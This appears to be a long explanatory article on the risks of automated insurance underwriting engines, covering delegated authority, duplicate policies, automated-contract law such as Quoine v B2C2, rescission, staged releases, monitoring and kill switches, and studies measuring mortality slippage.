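The software that binds a policy may belong to a company that won't pay the claims. At Lloyd's, policies are backed by the money of a syndicate's members, and a managing agent runs the syndicate. The managing agent can authorise another firm, called a coverholder, to accept risks on the syndicate's behalf. Elsewhere, such a firm is usually called a managing general agent. It often earns commission on each sale, so it has less reason than the insurer to turn business away.

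Lloyd's *Wording expectations for contracts of delegation* requires the contract to cover the scope of the coverholder's authority, the maximum premium income, the limits of liability, the permitted territories, reporting and termination. The coverholder may not use its authority until every party has executed the contract.

An engine can use up such limits quickly. With a premium limit of $5 million and an average premium of $700, the coverholder can sell 7,142 policies. At 40 policies a minute, that takes just under three hours, so a monthly report would show the breach weeks too late. The LMA's *Coverholder Audit Scope Guidance* (2025), from the trade association for Lloyd's managing agents, allows for checks on accumulation and premium either before each policy or at regular intervals, but only checking before each policy is safe at this speed.

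The LMA also expects the managing agent to approve any automated system that quotes or binds without the coverholder's intervention. Approving the system once is of little use if its model changes every month, so the contract should state which changes need new approval.

### Two policies from one purchase

Suppose a customer presses "buy" and the server binds the policy and charges $700, but the phone loses its connection before the confirmation arrives. If the phone repeats the request, the server may bind a second policy for the same car and charge another $700. But if a request never reaches the server and the phone doesn't repeat it, the customer may drive away uninsured.

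The remedy is a unique request key. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard, describe a method that payment companies such as Stripe already use:

1. The phone creates a long random key for the purchase and sends it with the request.
2. If the server has not seen the key before, it processes the request and stores the key with the result.
3. If the same request arrives again, the server returns the stored result without binding a second policy.
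4. If the first request is still running, the server returns a conflict error, and the phone can try again later.

The server also rejects a known key that arrives with different details, so a customer who changes the start date needs a new key.

This works only if the phone reuses the key on every attempt and the server saves the key and the policy in a single step. If the server saves them separately, a crash between the two saves could leave a policy with no key, and the next attempt would create a second policy. The key also can't prevent duplicate cover when a broker and an owner each buy a policy for the same shop, so the engine has to search for an existing policy on the same property and dates.

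### Contracts that nobody meant to make

An insurer can be bound by a policy that none of its employees knows about. The English High Court reached this conclusion in a 2007 case about software that brokers used to buy policies from several insurers. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), each insurer had set its criteria in advance and invited brokers to contract through the software, so it was bound by the policy the software automatically generated.

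*Quoine* is a harder case because the price was absurd. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing orders on it. After Quoine changed some passwords in April 2017, its trading program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing new orders. Six days later, so few orders remained that the exchange's software forced two customers' accounts to buy ether, a cryptocurrency, at the best price on offer. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to offer ether at a default price of 10 bitcoin when it lacked market data. The two accounts bought ether from B2C2 in 13 trades at about 250 times the going rate of 0.04 bitcoin.

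Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. A majority of the court held that this broke Quoine's contract with B2C2, which described filled orders as irreversible. The majority reasoned that the two customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, but not about a term of the trades. Both sides had used deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The majority therefore decided whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake by examining what its programmer knew between writing the code and the trades. The programmer had chosen the default mainly to keep the software running and had not seen trading at that price as a real possibility.

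Jonathan Mance, one of the five judges, dissented. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) explains that he would have allowed relief because B2C2 recognised a fundamental error as soon as it looked at the trades the next morning. His approach avoids an absurd result, but it leaves every automated contract open to later review. The majority pointed out that the parties could have bargained for a right to review their trades but had not.

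An insurer could make a similar mistake if its engine lost a data source, fell back on a default and sold $700 policies for $70. The buyer would usually be a person, so a court could ask what that person knew without examining a programmer's state of mind. A buyer might reasonably think $630 was a good deal, but would find it harder to explain believing the same of $70. The Singapore ruling does not bind British or American courts, and its test may not suit a language model that gives different answers to the same application.

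Quoine's website carried a notice that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts found that this gave it no contractual right to do so. An insurer that wants to correct obvious pricing errors should reserve the right to do so in the terms the customer accepts, though consumer law may still restrict that right.

### What either side can undo

Customers can cancel a new policy more easily than insurers can. In the UK, customers can generally cancel within 14 days, or 30 for life insurance, and US states typically give buyers of life insurance a "free look" of 10 to 30 days. Many US states let an insurer cancel a new car or home policy for underwriting reasons during roughly the first 60 days, but only for a short list of reasons after that. Cancellation ends cover from a future date, so the insurer still has to pay for a fire that happened before that date.

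Rescission treats the policy as though it had never existed. The insurer normally returns the premium and pays no claims, even for losses that have already happened. To rescind, it generally has to show a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that mattered to its decision or price. In US life insurance, the right to rescind usually ends after a two-year contestability period, though some states make an exception for fraud.

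Britain's Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012 allows a smaller penalty when a customer answers carelessly but a correct answer would only have raised the premium. The insurer may reduce the claim in proportion, so a customer who paid £600 instead of £800 would receive 75% of the claim.

These remedies for false answers do not help an insurer when the applicant answered truthfully and the engine misread a record, because there was no misrepresentation. All 24 life insurers in Klein and Li's survey said they rescind for material misrepresentation. Of the 15 that audit policies after issue, five said they always rescind when an audit shows that they should have declined the case, and ten said they sometimes do. One insurer added that it would always do so "assuming misrep".

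### Checking only after a loss

In post-claim underwriting, the insurer checks a customer thoroughly only when that customer makes a claim. United Policyholders' *Kerrigan v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Company* (2014) uses the term for insurers that deny claims based on information they already had or could have obtained when the customer applied. Haffner Law, a firm that represents claimants, says in *Post-Claims Underwriting In California* that attempts to rescind policies after a loss are particularly common in health, disability and life insurance.

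Checking records only after a claim can be cheap for the insurer. Suppose it sells 10,000 policies at $700 each, 300 of them to applicants who gave a false answer serious enough for rescission, and 5% of all customers claim within the year. Buying an $8 record for every applicant would cost $80,000, while buying one only for the 500 people who claim costs $4,000 and exposes about 15 of the false answers. The insurer refunds those 15 customers' premiums and refuses their claims. It keeps the $199,500 paid by the other 285, whose policies it could have rescinded if they had claimed.

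The customer bears the loss, possibly after years in court. Barclay Damon's *New York State Appellate Court Grants Insurer's Motion to Rescind Policy* describes an owner whose house was damaged by fire in 2015. The insurer refused the claim because the owner had another home and was not living in the insured one. A jury found that the insurer had not proved that the misrepresentation was material, and the owner won a $300,000 judgment, but the insurer won rescission on appeal. PLUS (2025), a professional liability insurance association, describes a May 2025 California case in which a court let Mount Vernon Fire Insurance rescind five consecutive policies and recover the legal fees it had spent defending the customer.

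Insurers need some remedy of this kind. If false answers had no consequences, more people would give them, and honest customers would pay higher premiums. That argument is much weaker when the insurer could have bought the missing record for $8 but skipped it to save three seconds.

US courts disagree about how much an insurer must do with information it already has. Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog's *Insurers Cannot Rely on Rescission If They Fail to Inquire* describes an insurer, Star, that asked questions and then ignored inadequate answers for nearly two years. The court ruled that Star had waived its right to rescind. In the Mount Vernon case, the court allowed rescission even though the customer's predecessor had sent the relevant information to the insurer's parent company three years earlier, as Mondaq's *No Second Bite at the Apple* reports. An Illinois court excused a four-year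 gap because the insurer had not known about the problem at renewal and acted promptly once it found out, according to Simpson Thacher's *Insurer Entitled to Rescission of Policy Based on Material Misrepresentations* (2025).

An insurer whose engine binds policies before all the data arrive could easily end up in Star's position. If a late claims history contradicts the application and the insurer files it unread, the customer can argue that the insurer had the information and did nothing. The insurer should compare late records with the application within days, while it can still cancel the policy and the customer has time to find another.

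### Releasing a new version

Much of this trouble is avoidable if the insurer finds an engine's faults before most customers meet them. A cautious release has six steps:

1. Replay past cases. Engineers run the new version on the stored snapshots of, say, 50,000 old applications and look for an explanation wherever a decision or price has changed.
2. Run it silently. The new version processes live applications beside the old one, but only the old version's decisions reach customers. This can reveal late data and unfamiliar inputs that the replay missed.
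3. Release it to a small share of applicants, perhaps 1%, chosen at random. This is the first test of how customers respond to its prices.
4. Compare the two versions' acceptances, referrals, prices and sales, separately for each region and broker.
5. Expand in stages, with enough time at each stage for problems to appear.
6. Keep the old version ready, and rehearse the switch back to it.

The random choice in step 3 should be made once per person, not once for each request. Otherwise a shopper whose enquiry arrives through several brokers could get quotes from both versions. In US states that require filed rates, the insurer also has to make sure its filings allow both sets of prices.

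Knight Capital, an American stock trading firm, lost over $460 million in 2012 despite releasing new software in stages. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, that server ran a defective old function, which kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

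Knight's attempted rollback made the problem worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. A rehearsal would probably have exposed this. Insurance losses build up more slowly than trading losses, but they are also easier to miss, because claims on an underpriced policy may not arrive for months.

### How far a fault spreads

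Suppose an engine binds 40 policies a minute, a fault affects 2% of them, and nobody notices for six hours. The number of affected policies is:

40 × 2% × 360 = 288

At $2,000 per wrong acceptance, as in the earlier example, those policies cost the insurer $576,000. Faster detection and volume limits both reduce the damage:

| Control | Calculation | Affected policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None for six hours | 40 × 2% × 360 | 288 |
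| Detection after 30 minutes | 40 × 2% × 30 | 24 |
| New version limited to 1% of applicants for six hours | 0.4 × 2% × 360 | About 3 |
| Automatic pause after 1,000 policies | 1,000 × 2% | 20 |

The automatic pause works even if nobody has noticed a fault, because the engine reaches 1,000 policies after 25 minutes and must then wait for a person to check them.

A fault that lowers prices affects more policies than this, because shoppers are more likely to accept a low quote. Suppose the 40 policies a minute come from 800 quotes, of which 5% lead to a sale. The fault affects 16 of those quotes, which would normally produce 0.8 sales. If one in five shoppers accepts the mistaken price, they produce 3.2 sales instead, and the number of mispriced policies sold over six hours rises from 288 to 1,152.

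### What to watch, and when to stop

An insurer can't wait for claims to reveal a fault, so it has to watch the engine's inputs and decisions. Each of the useful signals can also change for harmless reasons:

| Signal | Possible fault | Harmless explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance rate | A rule has stopped running | An advertisement has attracted safer applicants |
| Average price | A price factor is wrong or missing | More young drivers are applying |
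| Missing-data rate | A supplier or the matching software has failed | The insurer has entered a state with slow records |
| Input drift (a change in the mix of feature values) | A supplier has changed what a field means | The season has changed |
| Concentration by broker or place | Someone has found an underpriced group | A large broker has joined |

Overall averages can hide a fault. If the engine underprices 2% of quotes by 30%, the average price falls by only 0.6%, which an ordinary change in the mix of shoppers could also cause. But if the underpriced quotes are all the quotes from one county, that county's average falls by 30%.

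Summary measures of drift have the same weakness. The population stability index compares the old and new shares of each category of a feature:

index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Analysts often treat a population stability index below 0.1 as unimportant. If the share of applications with no claims history rises from 2% to 6%, the index is only about 0.046, even though the missing-data rate has tripled, so that rate needs its own alarm. Some faults, such as a long-standing error in how a model assesses one group, change none of these signals, and only random audits or claims will expose them.

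An alarm also has to reach someone who can act on it. At Knight, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted. Knight's main risk monitor depended on people watching it and did not display the limits they were supposed to enforce. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. An insurer could compare the number of policies bound with the number of purchases and payments.

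After an alarm, the insurer can cap the number of new policies, refer every application to an underwriter, or stop binding policies. A cap suits a weak signal because it limits the damage while staff investigate. Referral is practical only if the insurer can narrow it to, for example, one county or one broker. If an engine binds 40 policies a minute, referring every application would send underwriters at least 2,400 cases an hour, which is 400 hours of work at ten minutes each.

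After a strong alarm, it is safer to stop binding all policies first and then resume for applications that the fault clearly doesn't affect, because in the first few minutes nobody knows what share of policies is affected. A complete stop can, however, cost the insurer more than the fault. If a good policy earns $80, a wrong acceptance costs $2,000, and the engine wrongly accepts 2 of 100 policies, the other 98 earn $7,840 and the two lose $4,000, so the insurer still makes money by continuing. It starts to lose money when the fault affects just under 4% of policies. This calculation leaves out customers whom the engine overcharges or wrongly declines.

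The stop has to work at the binding step, because turning off new quotes doesn't affect those already sent. If a quote is an offer that stays open for 30 days, a customer could accept the faulty price weeks after engineers have repaired the engine. The insurer therefore has to find the quotes from the faulty version, withdraw those it legally can, and send corrected ones before the customers accept.

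## Measuring how often automatic acceptances are wrong

Life insurers can measure unusually directly how often fast acceptances are wrong, because they can underwrite the same person twice. The insurer first makes a decision using the accelerated process, then makes a second one after adding the medical tests that process waived. If the two decisions put the applicant in different risk classes, the insurer counts the case as a misclassification.

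Waiting for deaths to reveal wrong acceptances would take far too long. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 accelerated policies and expects one death per 1,000 each year, or ten in total. If the true rate were 12% higher, there would be about 11 deaths a year, but chance often moves a count of ten by three in either direction. The insurer would need roughly 280 deaths to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. That would take 28 years at the expected rate, or somewhat less because death rates rise as policyholders age.

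*Surprise Findings* (2026), by the reinsurer PartnerRe, says that credible direct measurements are still many years away. *Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Herzog, Munich Re, 2024) points out that most US programmes began only in 2017 or 2018 and mainly accept younger, healthier people. Insurers can shorten the wait by pooling their records. The Society of Actuaries' research arm and LIMRA have asked them for policy and death data from 2018 to 2024 and details of their underwriting practices (SOA Research Institute, 2025).

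### Underwriting the same person twice

A random holdout is an application that qualified for the fast route but that the insurer randomly chose for full underwriting before making an offer. The process has five steps:

1. The engine handles the application as usual, and the insurer records the risk class it would have offered.
2. Software selects some of the applications that the engine would have accepted.
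3. The selected applicants have a medical examination and give blood and urine samples.
4. An underwriter chooses a class using all the evidence, and the insurer bases its offer on that decision.
5. The insurer compares the two classes.

Some insurers select holdouts before the engine has finished, so they include applicants the engine would have referred anyway. This makes the engine's acceptances look worse than they are. Munich Re's *Random holdouts* recommends selecting only from applications that have passed every rule. Other insurers send holdouts straight to full underwriting without recording the engine's class, so they can't compare it with the underwriter's.

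A post-issue audit takes place after the decision:

1. The insurer issues the policy.
2. It later selects some of its new policies at random.
3. It requests a statement from the customer's doctor or an electronic health record.
4. An underwriter reads the record and assesses the customer as if the application were new.
5. The insurer compares the classes. If the customer misrepresented something material, it may also rescind the policy.

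Insurers also run targeted audits, for example on policies from an agent with a poor record. These find more mistakes per file checked, but they cannot show how common mistakes are among all customers.

### Munich Re's study of 33,000 lives

Munich Re collected the results of random checks on more than 33,000 people in 30 US programmes, using data up to the end of 2023. Sixteen programmes supplied holdouts and 18 supplied audits; four of these supplied both. The samples ranged from 74 cases to more than 5,000.

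The second decision gave the same risk class in 81% of cases. The other 19% overstates the share of bad acceptances, because some applicants deserved a better class than the accelerated process gave them, and many of the rest differed by only one class. Seeman and Herzog therefore also estimated mortality slippage, the extra expected mortality, relative to full underwriting, that results from misclassification. It was 12% in the holdouts and 15% in the audits.

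These figures describe accelerated underwriting, most of which still involved an underwriter. In the 2024 survey behind Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting trends*, the average acceleration rate without human review was only 11%. The figures therefore mostly measure the effect of dropping the medical tests, not how often an engine makes mistakes when working alone.

### How misclassifications become a slippage figure

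To calculate slippage, an actuary assigns a relative mortality to each risk class. Suppose an insurer checks 100 people to whom the engine had given a class with a mortality of 1.00:

| Result of the review | Cases | Assumed mortality | Cases × mortality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same class | 81 | 1.00 | 81.0 |
| Slightly worse class | 12 | 1.25 | 15.0 |
| Much worse class | 4 | 2.00 | 8.0 |
| Better class | 3 | 0.80 | 2.4 |
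| Total | 100 | | 106.4 |

Total mortality is 100 under the engine's classes and 106.4 under the review's, so slippage is 6.4%. If one of the 81 unchanged cases should have been a decline, with a mortality of 5.00, the total would rise to 110.4 and slippage to 10.4%, but agreement would fall only from 81% to 80%. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that a programme is safe.

When the engine uses several classes, the actuary divides the average mortality on review by the average mortality the engine assigned. Holt (2023), in *Confusing the Matrix Part II*, warns against averaging the individual ratios instead. If one applicant moves from 0.50 to 1.00 on review and another stays at 2.00, the ratios are 2 and 1, which average 1.5, a 50% increase. But total mortality has risen only 20%, from 2.50 to 3.00.

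The figure of 5.00 for a decline is the least certain input, because insurers have no claims records for people they refused to insure. By convention, they assume these people's mortality is about 500% of standard. PartnerRe's earlier research put the average at 550%, with some cases far higher. Its 2026 study matched life insurance applicants' laboratory results with death records. Applicants with a single result bad enough for a decline had mortality above or below 550%, depending on the test. Because the death records were incomplete, PartnerRe compared these applicants with others who had ordinary results instead of counting deaths directly. In the invented sample, raising the assumed mortality for a decline from 5.00 to 5.50 increases slippage to 10.9%, and raising it to 10.00 increases slippage to 15.4%.

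The timing of the extra deaths also varies. PartnerRe found that excess mortality was concentrated in the first few years among people with very high levels of GGT, a liver enzyme, but was steadier among people with a body mass index above 50. An insurer that applies the same multiple every year will therefore expect the high-GGT group's claims too late.

Slippage also mixes mistakes about whom to insure with mistakes about which class to put them in. In *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates*, Hu and Pickett (2026), who work for the reinsurer RGA, separate the two and find that accepting people whom full underwriting would have declined usually contributes most to slippage. These missed declines add to the insurer's expected deaths. If full underwriting would have insured the customer at a higher price, the engine's mistake costs the insurer premium but adds no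 expected deaths. An insurer can offset pricing errors by tightening the rules for its best classes, but to avoid missed declines it needs evidence that reveals them.

### Why audits agreed more often and still showed more slippage

Munich Re's audits gave the same class as the original decision in 86% of cases, compared with 77% for holdouts. It seems odd that the audits also produced the higher slippage, but the two methods find different mistakes. These invented results, which use the same mortality figures as before, come close to both of Munich Re's:

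| | Holdouts | Audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same class (1.00) | 77 | 86 |
| Slightly worse class (1.25) | 18 | 11 |
| Better class (0.80) | 3 | 0 |
| Decline (5.00) | 2 | 3 |
| Slippage | 11.9% | 14.8% |

The audits change fewer decisions than holdouts, but one extra decline outweighs many small corrections. In the real data, holdouts found more differences of one or two classes than audits did. They also found nine times as many applicants who deserved a better class, and these findings reduce the slippage figure. According to Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting and mortality slippage in the Canadian life insurance market*, about 70% of the adverse findings in holdouts were standard risks to whom the accelerated process had given a preferred (cheaper) rate. Audits more often found people who should have paid a substantial extra premium, waited before applying again or received no offer.

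The evidence each method uses is part of the explanation. Laboratory tests measure everyone against the same limits, so they pick up small differences. Cholesterol was the reason for misclassifications twice as often in holdouts as in audits, and a cholesterol result usually moves an applicant by only one or two classes. But the undisclosed illnesses and substance use that medical records reveal can lead to a decline. Build was the most common reason in both methods, but it often changed only which preferred class the applicant qualified for.

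The result also depends on the purpose of the review. According to Munich Re, insurers typically design audits to look for misrepresentation or other reasons to rate an applicant as a worse risk, whereas they use holdouts to find the correct class. Audits have also tended to put people in stricter classes than full underwriting would, so some of the 15% may come from the reviewers' caution. Holdouts can instead understate errors, because applicants with something to hide can withdraw before the tests.

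The true figure could therefore lie outside the 12% to 15% range. Seeman and Herzog regard holdouts as the best substitute for full underwriting but recommend using both methods. The combined agreement rate of 81% is less useful because a larger share of audits in the study would have raised it and made the programmes look more accurate.

### Differences by age, sex and policy size

Seeman and Herzog had details of individual policies for over 28,000 of the checks. Slippage was more than 1.25 times as high for men as for women. It rose with age, probably because older applicants have more conditions that a test would find. It fell as the amount of cover increased, perhaps because insurers require more data and use underwriters more often for large policies. Different kinds of customer may also buy large policies.

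*Accelerated Underwriting Analysis*, by Pickett and Kachelmuss, describes separate holdout data from RGA for 2020 to early 2023. Slippage was again lower on policies of $500,000 or more, but the gap between the sexes was much wider. Women's slippage was 40% below the programme average and men's was 40% above it, so men's slippage was about 2.3 times women's. Both reinsurers found more slippage among men, but an insurer should measure its own gap before building either ratio into its prices.

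In the RGA data, slippage was highest from age 40 upwards, but higher at 18 to 30 than at 31 to 40. Pickett and Kachelmuss suggest that people under 30 see doctors less often and so leave fewer records for the accelerated process to find. The best risk class had more than 1.5 times the overall slippage, partly because nobody in it could have qualified for a better one.

The newest figures are insurers' own estimates, from Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025). Of the insurers that answered, 66% put their slippage between 6% and 15%, and only 12% put it between 1% and 5%, down from 21% a year earlier. Munich Re had already seen slippage rise over its 11 years of data. New programmes joining the study explain part of the rise, but among programmes with several years of results, more were getting worse than better. *Leading with EHRs*, Innes and Dalton's Munich Re study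 of 144 applications with health records, gives a 25% mortality difference, but the two averages it compares cover different sets of cases.

Of the insurers that told Gen Re how they set prices, 21% made no allowance for slippage. This is reasonable only if they have measured slippage and found it small, or if their margins can cover it.

### What 300 or 3,000 checks can establish

Slippage estimates from small samples vary widely because a few declines contribute so much to them. Holt invented a set of 300 holdouts to resemble typical industry results. The estimated slippage in that set is 10.9%, and three missed declines, 1% of the cases, account for 3.4 percentage points of it.

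Holt and Shubert (2024) used bootstrapping in *Confusing the Matrix* to see how far chance could move this estimate. A program draws 300 cases at random from the original 300, returning each case before the next draw, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates slippage for the new set and repeats the process 100,000 times. The middle 90% of the results form a 90% confidence interval.

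Suppose the insurer had assumed 8% slippage when it set its prices. Holt and Shubert found that 300 checks were too few to rule out that rate. When they multiplied every count by ten, for a sample of 3,000, the estimate stayed the same but the interval narrowed, and they could conclude that slippage exceeded 8%.

The earlier invented sample of 100, with its one decline, behaves in the same way. If larger samples had the same proportions, a standard approximation gives these 90% intervals around the estimate of 10.4%:

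| Checks | Approximate interval |
| --- | --- |
| 300 | 6% to 15% |
| 3,000 | 9% to 12% |

With 300 checks, an insurer can tell that slippage is probably above zero and below 20%, but not whether 8% or 12% is the better assumption for its prices. Ten times as many checks would make the interval around the estimate only about a third as wide. Dividing those 3,000 checks by age, sex and sales channel would still leave a small sample in each group.

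Bootstrapping also gives too narrow an interval when a sample contains no declines, because the redrawn samples can't contain any either. If 1% of acceptances should have been declined, 100 checks have a 37% chance of finding none of them, and 300 checks have a 5% chance. Some actuaries add a small number of imaginary cases to the empty categories, but they have to choose that number by judgement.

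PartnerRe's *The Volatility Effect of Declinable Labs in Small Sample Sizes* simulates groups of 1,000 men aged 50, accepted without laboratory tests. With detection rates that PartnerRe considers average for current programmes, the median group contained nine men whom the insurer would have declined if it had seen their test results. One group in ten contained five or fewer such men, and one in ten contained 13 or more. If each of them had a mortality of 5.00 instead of 1.00, five would add 2.0 percentage points to slippage and 13 would add 5.2. Two insurers with identical programmes could differ this much by chance. The detection rates come from underwriters' judgement, so the median of nine is less reliable than the finding that chance affects results in groups of this size.

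Combining several years of checks gives a larger sample but can hide a recent change. If slippage is 10% for three years and 18% in the fourth, with the same number of checks each year, the combined figure is 12%. After introducing a new model or data source, an insurer may learn more from a few hundred recent checks than from thousands of old ones.

Estimates can also differ because they cover different periods. Holt's 10.9% is for the first year of cover. Over the life of the policies, his estimate fell to less than half of that in one projection, because the differences between risk classes fade with time. It stayed close to 10.9% in another projection, where customers who had received too good a price kept their policies longer, so more of the bad risks stayed on the books. Munich Re's 12% and 15% use the present value of future claims, so they are not directly comparable with an insurer's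 own first-year figure.

### Current practice and the people who withdraw

In Gen Re's 2025 survey, 59% of insurers used random holdouts, and 41% each audited policies using doctors' statements and using electronic health records. Among insurers that could estimate the share they checked, the average was 9% for holdouts and 11% for each kind of audit.

Canadian insurers held out about 5% of eligible applications for $500,000 or more in 2025, according to Munich Re, which advises aiming for several hundred to 1,000 holdouts a year instead of a fixed percentage. An insurer with 4,000 eligible applications would get only 200 holdouts at a 5% rate. Many programmes start with a high rate, sometimes 100% during a pilot, and reduce it as results accumulate.

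Insurers often choose more holdouts among older applicants and larger policies, where mistakes cost more, so they have to weight the results by each group's share of applicants. Suppose 20% of applicants are over 50, and slippage is 20% among them and 8% among the rest. The average across all applicants is 10.4%, but if half of the holdouts are over 50, an unweighted average gives 14%.

Munich Re stresses that holdouts measure a programme but do little to protect it. A 5% holdout rate catches only about one in 20 of the bad risks that the engine would otherwise accept, although the prospect of a test may make some applicants more honest. The tests delay applicants and require a blood sample, yet Munich Re complains that some insurers never use the findings to change their rules.

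Some applicants refuse to go through with it. In Munich Re's 2022 survey, the average withdrawal rate among holdouts was 10%. Many may simply dislike needles or have found a quicker insurer, and if they are as healthy as the rest, their absence does no harm. But suppose an insurer selects 1,000 people, 100 withdraw, and the remaining 900 show slippage of 12%. If the 100 would have had an average mortality of 2.00, the true figure is:

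(900 × 1.12 + 100 × 2.00) / 1,000 = 1.208

Slippage is then about 21%, and testing more people would not correct the estimate if the same kinds of people kept withdrawing. The reinsurer SCOR lists a high percentage of withdrawals as a warning sign when insurers monitor their agents. An insurer can at least compare the ages, answers and agents of those who left with those who stayed. Post-issue audits avoid this bias because they need nothing from the customer, but they miss people whose records the insurer cannot obtain.

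### Percentages or dollars

Hu and Kocisak (2026) argue in *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting* that the right measure of slippage depends on what the insurer wants from the programme. A slippage of 12% does not show whether a programme is worth having. The alternative to a percentage is the added present value of death benefits, the increase in expected future claims discounted to today's money.

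In one example, a 35-year-old man who does not use tobacco applies for $250,000 of cover for 20 years. The accelerated process puts him in the best class, but full underwriting would have put him in the standard class. This mistake is assumed to add $69 to the present value of expected claims.

Hu and Kocisak recommend comparing these costs with the programme's savings if it only saves money on policies the insurer would have sold anyway. Innes and Dalton assume that laboratory tests and a doctor's statement cost $175 per application. If 19 in 100 applicants like this man were misclassified at $69 each, the average cost would be about $13 per applicant, well below the $175 saved by skipping the tests. For PartnerRe's simulated 50-year-olds, with an average of $1 million of cover, the median cost of missed declines was $261,750 per 1,000 policies, or about $262 per policy, which is more than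 the $175 saved.

Slippage can also cost more on a large policy even when the percentage is lower. Suppose a $250,000 policy has expected claims of $1,000 and slippage of 16%, while a similar customer's $2 million policy has expected claims of $8,000 and slippage of 8%. Slippage costs $160 on the smaller policy and $640 on the larger one.

Hu and Kocisak prefer the percentage when the aim is to sell more policies. They treat slippage as a kind of sales promotion, because older customers and larger policies bring in more premium as well as costlier mistakes. The percentage is useful for comparing programmes, but the insurer still needs to know its profit margin. Suppose each policy has expected claims of $1,000 and earns a profit of $150 with full underwriting. Slippage of 12% adds $120 to claims, which leaves a profit of $30. Ignoring savings on tests, the insurer would have to sell five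 times as many policies to earn the same total profit, and faster decisions are unlikely to increase sales that much. Hu and Kocisak accept that the business must remain profitable, and they recommend tracking both measures whatever the aim. The dollar figure seems the better basis for a final decision, because an insurer can compare it directly with both savings on tests and extra profit from sales.

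### What the estimates leave out

Slippage is a forecast based on risk classes, and nobody has yet confirmed it against a large enough number of deaths. Insurers also calculate it by assuming that full underwriting is correct. But a laboratory test can miss an illness that a medical record would show, and two underwriters can read the same file differently. An insurer that fully underwrote the same applicants twice would therefore still find some disagreement.

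Hu and Pickett show how much this assumption can matter when the new process declines people whom full underwriting would accept. Suppose that, of 100 applicants, both methods accept 96, only full underwriting accepts two, and only the new process accepts the other two. The 98 people whom full underwriting accepts have an average mortality of 1.00, and the two it declines have a mortality of 5.00.

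Slippage is about 8% if the two people declined only by the new process were ordinary risks, as the usual calculation assumes. But the new process may have found something that full underwriting missed. If those two people also have a mortality of 5.00, each method has wrongly accepted two equally bad risks, and slippage is zero. Holdouts cannot show which is true, because they include only people whom the new process would accept.

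For the same reason, neither holdouts nor audits reveal wrongful refusals. A programme could turn away thousands of healthy people and still show low slippage. To find these mistakes, an insurer would have to offer full underwriting to a random sample of the applicants its engine declines. That would cost far less than insuring them all and waiting for claims, and applicants who passed could be offered cover.

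Like the health-record results, the main figures come from reinsurers with a stake in them. Munich Re, RGA and PartnerRe share the cost of claims, so they may press insurers to be cautious. Munich Re and PartnerRe also sell tools for reducing or monitoring slippage. The three reinsurers' findings mostly agree, but their studies share methods and assumptions, including the convention for declines. The Munich Re study also covers only programmes that check their decisions, and insurers that don't check may have worse results.

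### Applying the method to cars, houses and shops

These studies contain no misclassification rates for motor, home or commercial insurance, and the life insurance rates cannot be used in their place. Car insurers have no equivalent of a blood test that most underwriters would accept as more reliable. But they could have underwriters decide a random sample of applications using every available record. Home insurers could inspect some houses soon after binding coverage, and small-business insurers could telephone some new customers.

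Motor insurers can also learn more from claims. If 10,000 drivers average 0.1 claims a year, the insurer expects 1,000 claims, and chance usually moves that number by about 30. A 12% increase would add 120 claims and stand out within a year. The insurer still would not know which applicants an underwriter would have refused, and the cost of serious injuries would take much longer to emerge. House fires are rarer, so a home insurer that relied on fire claims would wait about as long as a life insurer.

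## What an underwriter's review catches, and what it misses

A common remedy for an engine's mistakes is to have an underwriter review cases. This adds little if the underwriter only applies the same rules to the same data. But an underwriter can also notice that two facts conflict, ask the applicant a question, use knowledge that isn't on the form, make an exception to a rule, or tell colleagues about a pattern across several files. Software can do some of this work.

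Rule-based checks are good at finding contradictions that somebody has thought of in advance, such as a licence number that differs between the application and the claims history. Language models can find others, as Roy and Singh's critic did. An underwriter is most useful for conflicts that nobody foresaw, such as a bicycle shop that reports no employees but insures tools for four mechanics.

An engine can also prompt the owner to say where the batteries charge overnight, once it has flagged that fact as missing. Following up a vague answer is harder. If the owner replies "in the back", an underwriter might ask whether anyone sleeps upstairs. A language model could generate that question too, but the insurer would have to decide in advance what counts as a sufficient answer.

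An underwriter may know something useful that isn't in any database, for example that a street floods even though the official map shows no risk. The insurer could record this for the engine, but until it does, only the underwriter can use it.

Software is least able to replace underwriters when a case calls for an exception. Suppose a rule declines any shop with two fires in five years. An underwriter who learns that both fires started next door can make an exception. The insurer could add a rule for such cases to the engine, but the next unusual case would still need a person. The freedom to make exceptions also allows favouritism and inconsistency.

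Monitoring software covers far more applications than any underwriter and is better at counting, but it counts only what the insurer records. An underwriter may notice a pattern the software doesn't count, such as the same odd phrase in four applications from different addresses, and mention it to a colleague who has read it in three more.

### Shared mistakes and scattered ones

Suppose an engine misprices 200 of 10,000 houses, and a team of 20 underwriters also misprices 200 in total. The engine's mistakes all come from one faulty rule that treats timber-framed houses as brick, so it undercharges all 200 owners. The underwriters make mistakes on every kind of house, and they overcharge some owners.

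The engine's mistakes are more dangerous than the underwriters', because low prices attract more owners of timber houses and one wildfire could burn many of those houses. They are also easier to repair, because once somebody finds the fault, one correction fixes all future quotes and a database search finds the affected policies. To find the underwriters' mistakes, the insurer would have to reread the files.

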